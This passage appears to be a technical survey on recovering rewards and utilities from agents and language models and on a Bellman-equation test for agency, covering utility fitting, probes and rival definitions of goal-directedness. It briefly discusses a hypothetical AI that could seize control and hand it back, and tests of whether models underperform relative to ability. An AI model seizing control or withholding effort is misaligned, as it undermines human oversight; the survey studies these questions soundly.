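Cao and colleagues showed that the choices of two agents with the same reward can determine that reward up to a constant if the agents' environments or discounts differ enough. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an easily checked condition for this. With 100 states and 4 actions, the two agents' value functions contain 200 unknown numbers, and the shared reward gives 400 linear equations linking them. The reward can be recovered up to a constant exactly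 when the matrix of these equations has rank 199. The rank can't reach 200 because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change either agent's choices.

The researcher needs the transition probabilities to write down this matrix. Its rank is very sensitive to small errors, so Rolland and colleagues derive a separate condition for estimated probabilities.

They also prove that no number of agents is enough if the state includes something that changes on its own, such as the weather. An agent that gets a bonus on sunny days makes the same choices in every environment as one that gets no bonus, because neither can affect the weather. Forecasts of Sunday's rain passed the check against the optimality equation for the same reason.

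Recovering the exact reward isn't always necessary. Rolland and colleagues give a weaker condition under which any reward that fits the observed agents also produces the best policy in a new environment.

Another approach is to assume the reward is simple, for example a weighted sum of a few known features. In the 100-state example, ten weights determine the whole policy, while an arbitrary policy takes 300 numbers to describe, so most policies fit no such reward. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the reward to be a readable computer program. A language model proposes programs, and an evolutionary search improves them until they explain an expert's behaviour. These rewards trained strong policies for simulated robots and phone tasks. But a reward can train a good agent without being the one the expert pursued, since shaping changes rewards without changing the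 best policy.

All these methods assume the agent is close to optimal for some reward. Rolland and colleagues note that empirical work in economics often rejects simple reward functions, and that people show biases that no such function explains.

### Counting the rewards that suit a policy

The 2024 Astra fellowship project that prompted Wentworth's end-reward check took another way around the free reward. Some policies are optimal for many more reward functions than others. The team therefore compared two ways of generating a policy. One draws a random reward for every transition, uniformly between −1 and 1, and picks a policy that is optimal for those rewards. The other picks a random action in each state. The coherence of a policy π is the ratio

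C(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random actions)

With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰ (about a million) policies, and choosing actions at random produces each of them equally often. If one random reward function in 100,000 leads to a particular policy, that policy's coherence is about 10.5.

Estimating the numerator by drawing rewards would take far too long, because hardly any draw leads to the policy in question. The team used Bayes' rule instead. Suppose a fair coin decides which method generates each policy, and let p be the probability that π came from a random reward. Then

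p = ½P(π | random reward) / [½P(π | random reward) + ½P(π | random actions)]

The halves cancel, and dividing p by 1 − p leaves

C(π) = p / (1 − p)

A researcher generates many policies by both methods and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a policy an 80% chance of having come from a reward, the policy's coherence is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

Rewards on every transition aren't very goal-like, so the team also defined a sparse version, which picks a random number k, puts random rewards on k transitions and leaves the rest at zero. The main experiments used this version in small random environments with 10 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.9. Transitions were deterministic, and every state had an action that led back to itself.

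The classifiers were given the policy, or a few features of it, but not the rewards. The most useful feature was the number of states in which the policy stays put, followed by the number of outgoing routes along the policy's path and then the number of steps before it enters a loop. Combining features raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04, and a neural network did little better than logistic regression.

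Staying put is informative because a random policy stays in about a quarter of the states, while an optimal one stays only where repeating the same reward beats going elsewhere. But a classifier that counts these states gives the same score to every policy with the same count, including one that wanders aimlessly before it settles. The score is the average coherence of those policies, so it can be far off for any one of them. The classifiers also failed to distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones, a distinction more closely related to whether an agent has long-term goals.

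### The classifier on trained policies

A follow-up switched to Taxi, a standard test environment in which a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. The researchers trained 50 agents with random rewards on every transition and 50 with random rewards only at the end of an episode, then trained classifiers to distinguish the two groups. This comparison resembles Wentworth's check because it tests whether a policy looks as if only the end of the episode matters.

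The agents learned by Q-learning, but the classifiers received only the agents' actions. The Q-values were much smaller in the end-reward group, so a classifier given them could have separated the groups by magnitude alone. With suitable settings and repeated attempts, the classifiers learned to distinguish the groups well.

The researchers then tested policies from outside both groups. Near-optimal taxi drivers and policies improved by tree search scored as more coherent. Taxi drivers with 70 to 80 altered actions, which made them go in circles, scored as less coherent. The researchers expected these results, but this is a mild test because an agent stuck in a loop is easy to spot.

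More worryingly, the taxi drivers' scores rose for roughly the first 10,000 episodes of training and then declined, although more practice shouldn't make a driver less goal-directed. The classifier's example agents had trained for only 1,000 episodes each, so it may have learned what lightly trained agents look like.

The measure also needs states that recur. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the exact same state almost never recurs, and the difference between end rewards and rewards everywhere disappeared. Language models have the same problem, because every text is a new state.

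### Utilities from forced choices

For language models, researchers have mostly asked about outcomes directly. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a kayak", and had 23 models say which of two they preferred. They asked each question ten times in each order. They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen to match the choice frequencies:

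P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If two outcomes have averages of 1 and 0 and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 92% of the time.

The fit could have failed, because Mazeika and colleagues used only 1,000 parameters to describe the 500 outcomes, fitted them to 8,965 comparisons and tested them on others. The fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's held-out preferences, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. Larger models had more consistent preferences, and the largest preferred x to y, y to z and z to x in under 1% of sampled triples.

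This shows that the models rank outcomes consistently. The Bellman equation is a stricter condition, because it also constrains how far apart the values are and relates them to the probability of moving from one state to another.

### Two-step processes

Mazeika and colleagues tested that link with 20 small processes, each with two starting states and two final states. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't. If he works hard, he has a 70% chance of a promotion and a 30% chance of burning out and leaving. If he doesn't, the chances are 20% and 80%. The researchers obtained the model's utilities for all four states and looked for final rewards R₁ and R₂ that fit them best:

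V(works hard) = 0.7R₁ + 0.3R₂
V(doesn't) = 0.2R₁ + 0.8R₂

They call the remaining misfit the instrumentality loss. A low loss should mean that the model values hard work for what it leads to. The loss was lower in models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation was −0.56, so MMLU scores account for about 31% of the variance in the loss. As a control, the researchers fitted the processes with unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. The loss was then higher and no longer fell as MMLU scores rose (correlation 0.13).

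The test is much less demanding than the ranking of 500 outcomes. The table shows how many numbers a researcher measures and how many free parameters are available to fit them.

| Test | Measured | Free | Left to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking of 500 outcomes | 8,965 comparisons | 1,000 | 7,965 |
| One process, final rewards only | 4 utilities | 2 | 2 |
| All 20 processes | 80 utilities | 40 | 40 |
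| One process, rewards in all four states | 4 utilities | 4 | 0 |

If burnout has utility 0 and promotion has utility 1, it remains to check whether Bob's utility is near 0.7 for working hard and near 0.2 for not working. Four random utilities would leave two-thirds of their variance unexplained on average, so even a rough match looks good by comparison.

A model could pass this test without considering which states lead to which. Suppose it rates each sentence by how pleasant it sounds, giving 1 to the promotion, 0.6 to working hard, 0.3 to not working and 0 to burning out. The best-fitting rewards leave only about 3% of the variance in these ratings unexplained, compared with 47% when the two sets of probabilities are swapped. So ratings of pleasantness would reproduce both the low loss and the higher loss in the control. A better test would use processes in which pleasantness and value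 differ. For example, a painful operation that usually cures a disease sounds bad but has a high value, so a model that rates pleasantness would rate it too low.

The paper's experiments on lotteries are stronger evidence. A 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing is a state with two possible successors, and its utility should equal the average of their utilities. The researchers measured all the utilities involved, so they could not reduce the error by fitting a reward. The error fell much more reliably with capability (correlation −0.87). It also fell when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 should be an average over the possible candidates. However, models could be consistent on lotteries with stated odds because they are good at arithmetic.

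Another result in the paper counts against a consistent value function. Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between $1,000 now and a different sum after 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbolic discount curve and fitted an exponential one poorly. These values therefore don't satisfy the Bellman equation with a constant discount, just as the average of several dopamine neurons didn't.

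### Criticism and replication

The size of the utilities depends on how researchers phrase the question. The paper's most striking claims are exchange rates between lives. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, which applies a similar method to newer models, cites the finding that GPT-4o values Nigerian lives at roughly 20 times American ones. A commenter reran the original code on GPT-4o and got a ratio of about 12. When the commenter stated in each option that the people in the other option would die, the ratio dropped to 2, and the number of Christian lives GPT-4o valued the same as one atheist life fell from 5.9 to 1.4.

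The commenter suspected that models were choosing between two pieces of news, without assuming that picking one prevents the other. The paper's first author replied that the prompts were meant to work that way, and agreed that the models have no single utility function. Letting the models reason before answering also brought the exchange rates much closer to 1. Mazeika and colleagues had found that utilities correlated strongly across languages, wordings and prompts containing unrelated software logs. These findings are compatible because a correlation stays high when the differences between utilities shrink in proportion. But a Bellman test combines the utilities of several states, so they must all come from the same framing.

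*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's ranking of countries changes with its deployment context. To test whether utilities change too, the study fits them separately in each context for 50 outcomes, with "no change" fixed at zero in every context.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for amounts rather than choices, such as how much a person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel. The answers departed greatly and persistently from even the best-fitting utility function. They are judgments about somebody else's preferences, so they don't directly contradict the earlier result. But they suggest that models can rank options consistently and still be inconsistent about how much better one option is than another, which matters in the Bellman equation.

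The consistent rankings replicate well. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven newer models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They then tested whether the models would work for the outcomes they said they preferred. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of its own ranking. Other language models judged the entries without seeing this promise.

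| Comparison | Share of wins for the first version |
| --- | --- |
| Preferred outcome vs dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort vs none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" vs "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome vs no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. A plea for effort helped in 25 of the 28, so the models could do better work and the judges could detect the improvement. The models may not have believed in the sponsor. But harmful outcomes made their work worse, so they didn't ignore the promise altogether. Training to avoid harmful requests could explain that effect even if the models weren't weighing outcomes.

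A model's choices in a realistic task may reveal more about its preferences than asking it about them. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose actions with uncertain results, then used those choices to estimate how the models trade off different errors, such as false positives and false negatives. These estimates described later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did.

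### Recovering rewards from language models

A language model trained on human feedback is a good subject for inverse reinforcement learning because its developers often have the reward function they used to train it. A researcher can recover a reward function from the model's answers and compare it with the original. The transitions are also known exactly, since each new state is the previous text plus the chosen token.

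*Insights from the Inverse* uses this approach to reconstruct training goals. It describes the maximum-margin method, which assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w·φ(s), and looks for weights under which the observed policy receives more reward than any alternative, by the widest margin. Suppose the features are politeness and length, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The trained model's answers average 0.9 for politeness and 0.5 for length. The only alternative considered is the untrained model, whose answers average 0.6 and 0.5. For weights of a fixed size, the margin is widest when all the weight is on politeness.

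The recovered reward depends heavily on the list of features. If a model prefers polite answers, which also contain less slang, and the list includes slang but not politeness, the recovered reward will penalise slang. Without such a list, any sampling language model is optimal for a final reward that favours the texts it already tends to write. The recovered reward therefore needs testing on new material, for example by checking whether it ranks unseen answers as the original reward function does. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests a further benchmark, comparing recovered rewards with cognitive science models of how people weigh competing goals.

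Even a good match would only describe whole answers. To estimate values partway through an answer, a researcher could sample continuations from that point, score them with the recovered reward, and compare the average with the output of a value probe such as Xu and colleagues'. If the two disagreed, the probe might be tracking correctness while the model's choices depended on something else, such as how confident an answer sounds.

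### Where choices and probes can be compared

Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility from the model's activations on a description of that outcome. The probes did little better than chance for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but for the 70-billion-parameter version they predicted preferences almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to its choices. The researchers conclude that larger models represent utility internally.

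That agreement is partly built in, since the probes were trained on the same choices. A model of this size has 8,192 activations per token, enough for a linear probe to assign almost any list of utilities to 500 different sentences. If the test pairs contain outcomes from the training pairs, the probe could succeed by memorising them, and the small model's failure would only reflect its inconsistent choices. Holding out whole outcomes or using Hewitt and Liang's control with shuffled labels would prevent this.

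Probes trained this way would also improve the two-step test. A researcher could fit the probe on unrelated outcomes, apply it to all four of Bob's states, and compute the residuals with no free rewards.

Inverse reinforcement learning and probing can give different values when an agent plays badly. In the grid experiments of Luo and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B's episodes often contained loops, although a probe trained on shortest paths could find better moves. Inverse reinforcement learning on those episodes would have to either assign a reward to the loops or treat them as noise. Values recovered from choices describe what the agent does, including its mistakes, while the probe's values show which moves would have been good.

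## Consistency across states as a test for agency

Agency here means choosing actions because of their expected effect on some outcome. A test for agency based on the Bellman equation needs evidence from both the agent's choices and the values in its activations, plus interventions to check whether the values affect the choices. Otherwise, the choices could come from a reflex that looks purposeful, and the agent may not use the values even if they are accurate.

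### The test as a procedure

Wentworth proposed his end-reward check for a value function that the researcher already has. If the researcher doesn't know whether a network has one, the check becomes a longer procedure, the Bellman test for short, with four conditions:

1. The researcher finds a candidate signal without assuming what the agent's goal is.
2. On new episodes, the signal satisfies the Bellman optimality equation with no reward before the end.
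3. The agent usually takes the action that leads to the highest reading.
4. When the researcher edits the signal, the agent's behaviour changes to match.

Suppose an agent walks through mazes that each have a red exit and a blue exit, with doors that sometimes jam. Using half the mazes, the researcher looks for directions in the activations along which the signal varies a lot but doesn't drift predictably. One such signal ends at 1 when the agent leaves by the red exit and at 0 when it leaves by the blue one. In the other mazes, the researcher tries every move at each junction several times and averages the signal after each move. At one junction the signal is 0.8, and the averages after the three possible moves are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The Bellman equation holds there because the signal equals the highest average, and the agent should take the first move.

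As before, the readings must differ between moves at most junctions, and the residuals must stay low over dozens of steps and be much lower than a step counter's.

Editing the signal to raise the reading for the current state doesn't favour any move over another, so the researcher has to change what the agent expects from particular moves or exits, for example by swapping the readings for red and blue. An agent that acts on the signal should then head for the blue exit by a short route, even from places where it has always chosen red. Almost any large edit changes behaviour somehow, so a change in behaviour is weak evidence that the agent uses the signal unless the agent stays competent.

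Not all four conditions are necessary for agency. Searching without a goal in mind only keeps researchers from finding what they expected. Low residuals are necessary only for agents that rate each state with a single number and care only about the far future. Any agent that acts on such ratings must mostly take the highest-rated action. Only the editing condition tests the causal claim in the definition, but an edit may fail just because the researcher changed the wrong direction.

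A network might qualify as an agent pursuing a far-future outcome if an internal signal forecasts that outcome with low Bellman residuals, the network picks the action with the best forecast, and editing the forecast changes the action. Other definitions of agency have weaker or different requirements.

### Rival definitions and measures

Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that anything whose behaviour the "intentional stance" predicts reliably and in detail really does have beliefs and desires, and he requires no particular internal signal. Taking this stance means treating something as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. A chess computer qualifies, because assuming that it wants to win narrows a large number of legal moves down to a few. Dennett excludes a lectern. One could say that it stays put because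 it wants to be at the centre of the civilised world, but we already knew it would stay put and made up the desire to fit, much as one can make up rewards to fit any set of values.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) presents a way to calculate whether the intentional stance suits a system. The researchers moved a marker around a grid with four balloons and compared two explanations of its path. In the first, the marker is a "device" that reacts only to the cell in front of it and its own last move. In the second, it is an "agent" that heads for one of the balloons, mostly by the best route, which they computed with the Bellman equation. Bayes' rule, starting from even odds, gives the probability that the marker is an agent. A path straight to a balloon was over 900 times more probable under the agent explanation, while running in circles for 25 steps was over 200 million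 times more probable under the device explanation. The values are part of the observer's model, so the method doesn't require looking inside the system. Orseau and colleagues say that even the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, strongly invites the intentional stance. Although the network only reacts to the current position, "it wants to win" is a far simpler description of it than its list of weights.

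*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse stands between two squares, and the cheese is in the right-hand one with probability 0.9. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the mouse learned that it now slips three-quarters of the time, going left would be the better choice, and an agent would switch to it. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

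Under this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent, because it would keep switching as before if someone replaced its heater with a cooler. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, since the designers would have built it differently for a cooler. Likewise, a policy whose weights no longer change generally counts as an agent only together with the training that produced it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adapts the definition for AI systems as "functional agency", which leaves aside whether the system experiences anything.

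Kenton and colleagues criticise the agents-and-devices approach because it considers only what a system actually does, and so could classify the pipe-blocking rock as an agent. Their own experiment would fit well into the Bellman test. The researcher would change what the actions do, let the agent learn about the change, and check whether the readings and the choices change together.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better one can predict behaviour by assuming a goal than by assuming random choice. For a single decision, their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

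MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(a|s) − log(1/n)]

Here n is the number of actions, and π_β is a policy that favours actions that serve the goal, more strongly as β grows. For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting policy has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random choice, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because β can be negative.

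MEG is zero for any outcome that the system can't affect, so a system that only forecasts rain scores zero for goals about rain. If the goal is unknown, the researcher searches over goals that depend on a chosen set of variables. The choice of variables matters a great deal, because every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the goal can be about its own actions. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very insightful. They also prove a result that resembles the local nature of the Bellman equation. If an agent's actions affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its score for tomorrow's state is at least as high as its score for next week's, so a researcher can find evidence of the goal without waiting a week.

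Tests of language models have to separate unwillingness from inability. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a method that Tom Everitt and colleagues published the same year. The method measures a model's abilities in controlled settings, computes the best it could do on a task with those abilities, and compares this with its actual performance. For example, if a model gets each of five steps right 90% of the time when tested separately, it should complete the whole task 59% of the time. A success rate of 30% would suggest that it isn't using its full ability. Zhou and Ackerman's 2026 writing competition used similar logic, since the models wrote better when urged to try hard than when writing for outcomes they preferred. Neither test shows whether a model that does its best is acting on values.

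The definitions disagree about simple cases:

| Definition or measure | Thermostat | Trained policy with fixed weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dennett | barely an agent | agent if the stance predicts it well |
| Orseau and colleagues | borderline | agent if a goal is the simpler explanation |
| Kenton and colleagues | agent only with its designers | generally agent only with its training |
| MacDermott and colleagues | positive score for temperature | score depends on its behaviour |
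| Bellman test | fails, as it has no value signal | depends on its activations |

### Systems that pass some or all of the test without being agents

A weather forecaster has low residuals because any consistent forecast satisfies the expectation equation, but it fails the Bellman test because it takes no actions that could maximise its forecast. Accuracy and goals are easy to confuse, as Kenton and colleagues' analysis of actor-critic training shows. They treat the critic as an agent that aims to predict reward accurately, and the actor as a separate agent that aims to get a high rating from the critic. By the same reasoning, a forecaster considered together with its training aims for accuracy, whatever event it forecasts.

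A chess evaluator that rates every position correctly for perfect play satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, with the opponent's best reply counted as part of the environment. It fails the test for agency only because it doesn't choose moves. Adding a one-line program that plays the highest-rated move would produce a system that passes, with no change to the evaluator. A tester therefore has to specify which components count as part of the system, and an evaluator's failure is weak evidence of what it would do as part of a larger one.

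A stored table of solved values is harder to exclude. For chess endgames with few pieces, such tables list the result of every position. A program that looks up each option and plays the best one has zero residuals and always maximises, and its moves change if someone edits an entry. It counts as an agent under the definition used here, but only in the sense that the listed results cause its moves. The foresight came from whoever computed the table. Changing V(B) from 1 to 0 in the chain from A to B can identify such cases, because a stored V(A) stays at 0.9, while a system that computes values as it goes would lower V(A) to 0. Failing this test shows only that the values are stored, which doesn't rule out agency, since people also rely on values they learned long ago.

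The fourth false positive is a model that tracks someone else's prospects. Suppose a language model writes out a chess game between a strong White and a weak Black. A signal in its activations estimates White's chances and has low Bellman residuals. White's moves maximise the signal, and editing the signal changes those moves. If the researcher looks only at White's moves, the model seems to want White to win. But the model also writes Black's moves, which lower the signal whenever Black plays well. The test therefore has to include everything the model does.

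If the model writes only White's moves, that check isn't available, but the researcher can instead change the prompt so that White is trying to lose. A goal of the model's own should persist across prompts. If a signal for White's winning chances no longer drives the moves after the change, the goal belonged to the character, or to the model and prompt together.

### Agents that fail

Some purposeful behaviour does not depend on a value signal. *Agency and Coherence* describes hypothetical replicators with random reflexes, each of which turns one situation into another. Many of them go round in circles or undo their own work. Selection favours those whose reflexes consistently lead towards situations that help them reproduce. The survivors act as if they had a goal, but the Bellman test would find no value signal inside them. Kenton and colleagues' definition could still count the replicators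 together with the selection process as an agent. If agency requires an expectation about outcomes, the replicators alone are not agents and should fail the test.

Habits are a harder case because they occur in creatures that are clearly agents at other times. On the value-free accounts of animal choice described earlier, an animal acting from habit doesn't consult any value, so a test that uses only familiar situations could miss its goals. Unfamiliar situations, or familiar ones in which the usual action has stopped working, are more informative.

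An agent can also follow a plan without rating states. The Sokoban network acts on a plan that researchers can read and redirect, although the plan's numbers leave out the penalty for each step. Rajcic and Søgaard cite work by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, who found neurons in mice that encoded progress through a task rather than a specific goal. Progress rises predictably during a task, so it fails the end-reward equation even if the mouse is acting purposefully. For such agents, a researcher could keep the editing condition but replace the residual check with a test of whether the decoded plan predicts later actions.

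Hyperbolic discounting violates the Bellman equation in a different way. Suppose an agent values a reward of r in d days at r/(1 + d). It can have 5 points on day 10 or 8 points on day 12. On day 0, the options are worth 5/11 = 0.45 and 8/13 = 0.62, so the agent prefers to wait for the 8 points. On day 10, they are worth 5 and 8/3 = 2.67, so it takes the 5 points. No constant discount fits these values, yet the agent chooses for the sake of an outcome each time. A researcher could allow for this by fitting a hyperbolic curve of unknown steepness and requiring the same steepness to fit every reading.

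Rewards that depend on history can make consistent values look inconsistent. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the Bellman equation treats information missing from the state as noise. Suppose a courier robot earns its reward only if the parcel came from the right depot, and its value signal is 1 after the right depot and 0 after the wrong one. Both routes pass through the same corridor equally often. If the researcher defines the state as the robot's location, the corridor's average value is 0.5, and the step from the right depot appears to have a residual of −0.5, even though the signal never changes during any single run. Adding the depot to the state removes this residual, but adding the whole history would create a tree in which choices can't contradict each other.

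Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that some sensible behaviour, such as tidying a workspace or writing notes for later, comes from a drive towards a good fit between agent and environment. They accept that this behaviour may also increase reward, but deny that maximising reward drives it. If they are right, some of an agent's actions won't follow its value signal even when the signal is accurate.

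Competing goals cause two kinds of failure, one of which comes from switching between goals. In one of Orseau and colleagues' examples, the marker moved towards one balloon and then turned towards another. The single-goal agent model explained this path worse than the device model did, with a negative log-likelihood of 92.1 against 64.5 (lower is better). A model that allowed occasional changes of goal scored 30.3, so the marker looked like an agent. In a Bellman test, the reading would jump at each switch, but the researcher could still test the stretches between switches.

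The other failure occurs when the agent compromises between goals. Suppose one signal values food and another values water. Option X provides 1 unit of food, Y provides 1 unit of water, and Z provides 0.6 of each. The agent chooses Z. If each signal gives the value of its own best option, both equal 1. The agent then maximises neither signal, and their sum of 2 exceeds the best available total of 1.2. If each signal instead predicts what the agent will get, both equal 0.6 and their sum satisfies the Bellman equation. Testing sums of candidate signals would detect this second arrangement but not the first.

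### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who gave the example of the man with debts and a sense of honour, makes his general argument in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*. He distinguishes preferences about the state of the world after a course of action from all other preferences, including those about what happens along the way. A restaurant customer might keep paying a cent to swap one pizza for another, returning to the first pizza again and again. This is self-defeating if the customer cares about which pizza they end up with, but not if they enjoy making the waiter run back and forth.

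Byrnes describes an AI that rates each plan both by how many paperclips will eventually exist and by how well the plan fits the idea "the humans will remain in control". A ranking of final states can't express that idea, because an AI could seize control and hand it back at the end. Byrnes's AI would therefore fail Wentworth's check even though it pursues a long-term goal. Byrnes objects that Wentworth's contrast between coherent long-term planners and uninteresting things like rocks leaves out agents of this kind.

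For example, suppose the man can clear his debt for certain by cheating, or with probability 0.7 by honest means. Being out of debt is worth 1 to him, and the act of cheating is worth −0.5. The expected value is 0.7 if he is honest and 0.5 if he cheats, so he stays honest and V is 0.7. The end-reward check ignores the −0.5, so it compares V with the larger of 1 and 0.7 and gives an error of 0.3.

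The researcher can account for him by adding one unknown penalty for cheating to the test. Any penalty of at least 0.3 explains this decision. In another situation, where honesty has only a 40% chance of success, he cheats and V is 0.5, so the penalty must be 0.5. If the same penalty fits hundreds of states, the signal has passed a demanding test, because adjusting one number can't correct hundreds of independent errors. The researcher still has to guess which kinds of action carry a penalty, and each additional penalty makes the test easier to pass.

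Another option is to record in the state whether the man cheated, and to rank "debt cleared honestly" above "debt cleared by cheating", so that all the reward arrives at the end. If he were instead penalized when he cheated, his signal would be 1 in both cases until the researcher subtracted the penalty, because an ordinary value function leaves out penalties the agent has already received.

In the comments on *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, one reader suggested that useful agents may need preferences about how whole worlds unfold, and that any parts of an agent without such preferences would be exploited by the parts that have them. Byrnes replied that caring about both the year 3000 and the year 4000 still counts as a preference about future states. His test was whether events during the course of action affect the decision. This widens the end-reward case, because rewards may arrive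 at several distant times and the reward-free equation has to hold only between them.

### Whether internals should count

Two systems can behave identically now but differ in ways that affect what they do next. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) compares two parked cars. The couple in one are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Only the second car is likely to drive off, once its couple settle their argument.

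Her other example is an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. If it prefers better access and lower cost but weighs them differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards, and it or its makers have a reason to change it. Observed behaviour can hide this kind of internal conflict, since an observer could say that the program wanted exactly this sequence. Residuals measure the conflict, which is a good argument for the Bellman test. Grace acknowledges that it isn't obvious what inside a system counts as a preference. A signal that passes the editing condition is a reasonable candidate.

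Dennett's view gives internal structure a smaller role, because he holds that having beliefs is nothing more than behaving in ways that can be reliably predicted by attributing beliefs. He doesn't think this makes belief subjective. He imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics. They would still miss a real pattern if they didn't see that many different finger movements would have placed the same order.

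Dennett also argues that sophisticated behaviour constrains a system's internal structure. A simple thermostat could equally well control the water level in a tank, but one that detects shivering occupants, buys its own fuel and infers that Winnipeg is cold in December needs such specialised internals that it could hardly control anything else. *Grokking the intentional stance* adds that an intentional model meant to predict behaviour in new situations should mirror the real causes of that behaviour as closely as possible. Someone who starts from Dennett's position therefore still has a practical reason to look for value signals.

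MacDermott and colleagues give a similar reason. Two almost identical policies can get very different MEG scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment. Understanding the algorithm behind the policies might reveal a goal that holds in both places. The researchers hope to measure a network's goal-directedness towards functions of its own hidden states, which would bring MEG close to the Bellman test.

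*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* argues that talk of goals is justified when an animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many kinds of sensory input, and no single mechanism accounts for just those behaviours. A thermostat fails this criterion because one switch explains everything it does. The criterion seems to favour behavioural evidence, but a value signal that passed the Bellman test would itself be a single mechanism behind varied behaviour, and finding it would surely strengthen the claim that the system has a goal.

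### The case for rejecting the test

Rajcic and Søgaard reject both behavioural and internal measures of goal-directedness. They argue that such a score describes how well a modelling framework fits a system, not an objective property of the system. One of their arguments is that different networks can implement the same goal in entirely different ways. To show this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two sorting tasks and then trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's weights. The classifiers did no better than chance.

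This experiment has little bearing on the Bellman test. Sorting points into two classes involves no sequence of actions, and raw weights are a poor place to look for a goal. The Bellman test also doesn't assume that goals look alike across networks, because it checks how readings within one network relate to each other.

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that part of a goal can lie outside the agent. For example, a mouse may search for cheese while representing only something yellow. The test would then find a signal for yellow things rather than for cheese. That seems acceptable, since the signal correctly predicts that the mouse will run to a yellow sponge.

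The objection about precision is harder to answer. The goal of winning a tennis match is hard to distinguish from the goal of winning it by a certain margin. The Bellman test shares this problem, because many sets of final values can satisfy the equation and explain the same choices. Researchers can separate two candidate goals by creating situations where the goals would lead to different actions, but they have to think of both goals first.

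Consistency is hardest to test when other agents are present. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice competing for one piece of cheese. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The value of each move depends on how the rival will respond, so values that are consistent against one rival can be inconsistent against another. A researcher can hold the rival's policy fixed during a test, but the result may not carry over to settings where all the agents adapt.

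Rajcic and Søgaard recommend observing systems in realistic simulations with many agents, without first deciding what a goal is. This is useful for safety because a system can steer reliably towards a harmful outcome through reflexes or plans that have no value signal. Failing the Bellman test is therefore weak evidence that a system is harmless. However, they acknowledge that simulations may not resemble the situations in which people eventually use the system.

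### Agency as a matter of degree

Kenton and colleagues' definition classifies a system as an agent or not, while the other measures give numbers that are easy to misread. A probability of 0.5 from Orseau and colleagues' method means that the observer can't tell whether the system is an agent, not that the system is partly one. MEG does measure degrees of goal-directedness, but a low score can reflect an easy goal. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a windy grid next to a cliff by enlarging the goal area in steps. The optimal policy's score for the true reward fell as the goal got easier, because more policies would reach it by chance. The score stayed high when the researchers instead searched for the best-fitting goal, because the policy always went to the nearest goal squares, as if pursuing a narrower goal.

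The Bellman test measures the size of the residuals, the share of choices that maximise the signal, and the share of edits that redirect the agent. A network can do well on one measure and badly on another, so combining them into one score would hide how networks differ. For example, one network might have very consistent values that influence only a third of its choices, while another always acts on badly inconsistent values.

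Consistency can also depend on how many steps separate the states being compared. A network's readings may be consistent over five steps but unrelated over fifty. The network would then qualify as an agent with short-range goals, and the distance at which its residuals rise above the baselines would indicate how far ahead those goals extend.
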